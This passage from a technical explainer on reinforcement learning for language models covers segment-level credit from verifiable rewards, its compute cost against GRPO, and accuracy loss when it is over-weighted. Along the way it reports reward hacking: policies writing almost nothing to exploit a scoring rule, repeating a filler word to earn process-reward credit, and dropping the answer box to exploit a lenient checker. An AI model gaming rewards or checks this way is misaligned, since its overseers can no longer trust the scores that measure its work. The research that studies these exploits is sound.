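Shihab and Afrin didn't train policies against the reward model, before or after the repair. A policy can try far more than 45 edits and isn't limited to the kinds the experimenters thought of, so their counts probably understate what reinforcement learning could find. The minimum rule also looks safer in their tests than in training, because the tests started from complete solutions and mostly added text, whereas the policies that exploited the rule did so by writing almost nothing.

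### Step credit from checked answers

Step-level credit can be estimated without a learned score. Segment Policy Optimization, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2025, estimates each segment's credit from the final verifiable reward. As with the advantage rewards described earlier, the credit is the change in the success rate of sampled continuations. If 2 of 4 continuations succeed from the start of a segment and 3 of 4 succeed from its end, the segment's credit is 0.25.

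This removes the exploit that Gao, Xu and colleagues found. A step consisting of the word "ready" barely changes the chance of success, so its average reward is about zero, however often the policy repeats it. A process reward model trained on such success rates can still give the word a positive score, because it only predicts the success rate. Estimates from fresh continuations are noisy, but the noise has no lasting pattern for the policy to exploit.

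The policy can still exploit gaps in the checking program. A segment earns credit if it makes a lucky guess more likely, just as a lucky guess earns an ordinary verifiable reward. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case. Their default program looked for the answer in a marked box, but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. Policies trained with it gradually stopped using the box. A stricter program prevented this without lowering accuracy.

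#### What the extra credit costs

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, and Singh and colleagues measured whether the benefit justifies it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems with GRPO. Some runs used only the verifiable reward for the whole solution. Others cut each solution into six segments and sampled up to four continuations from each of the five cuts. Both rewards come from checked answers, so the comparison varies the reward's granularity while keeping its source the same.

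With four continuations per cut, the segment reward led by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the continuations accounted for 91% of the generated text. By the time both methods had generated the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO had made 584 updates and the segment reward only 50. These are the differences from ordinary GRPO at equal cost, averaged over 12 paired runs:

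| Continuations per cut | Equal number of generated tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

The deficits are smaller at equal training time because generating continuations in large batches takes less time per token than updating the policy. In a further study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues trained with four versions of the segment reward for as long as with ordinary GRPO. All four scored below GRPO, the closest two by 1.1 points.

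One of the four versions, adapted partly from Segment Policy Optimization, also trained the policy on the continuations instead of discarding them. It trailed by 5.2 points because the larger updates took up most of its training time. This doesn't test Segment Policy Optimization itself, since the training recipe was different. The models were also small and the solutions short. Segment credit might help more on long problems that a policy rarely solves.

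Predicting success with a learned model takes much less compute. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicts success from the policy's internal activity, and refitted it at every update using newly checked solutions. The two versions they tried ended within one point of ordinary GRPO on average when trained on the same number of tokens, and about one point behind when trained for the same time. Neither version gave a clear benefit, but neither collapsed the way training on summed step scores did, perhaps because the frequent refitting kept the predictions from becoming outdated.

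#### Harm without a learned score

A segment reward based on checked answers can still reduce accuracy if it is weighted too heavily. In a separate study that compared methods after equal numbers of updates, Singh and colleagues standardised the segment rewards within each solution before adding them to the whole-answer reward. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO when the segment rewards had a weight of 1 or less, but 12.4 points lower at a weight of 5.

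At checkpoints throughout training, the segment reward still pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the change that would raise accuracy, with a similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. But greedy accuracy fell from 25% to 12% over the same period. The policy's choices became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the runs with a low weight.

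Singh and colleagues say this is consistent with over-optimising the reward. It differs from the failures of process reward models, because there was no learned score to exploit and the policy's answers didn't grow longer. A simpler explanation may be that the updates were too large, since a small step in one direction can improve the policy while a larger step in the same direction harms it.
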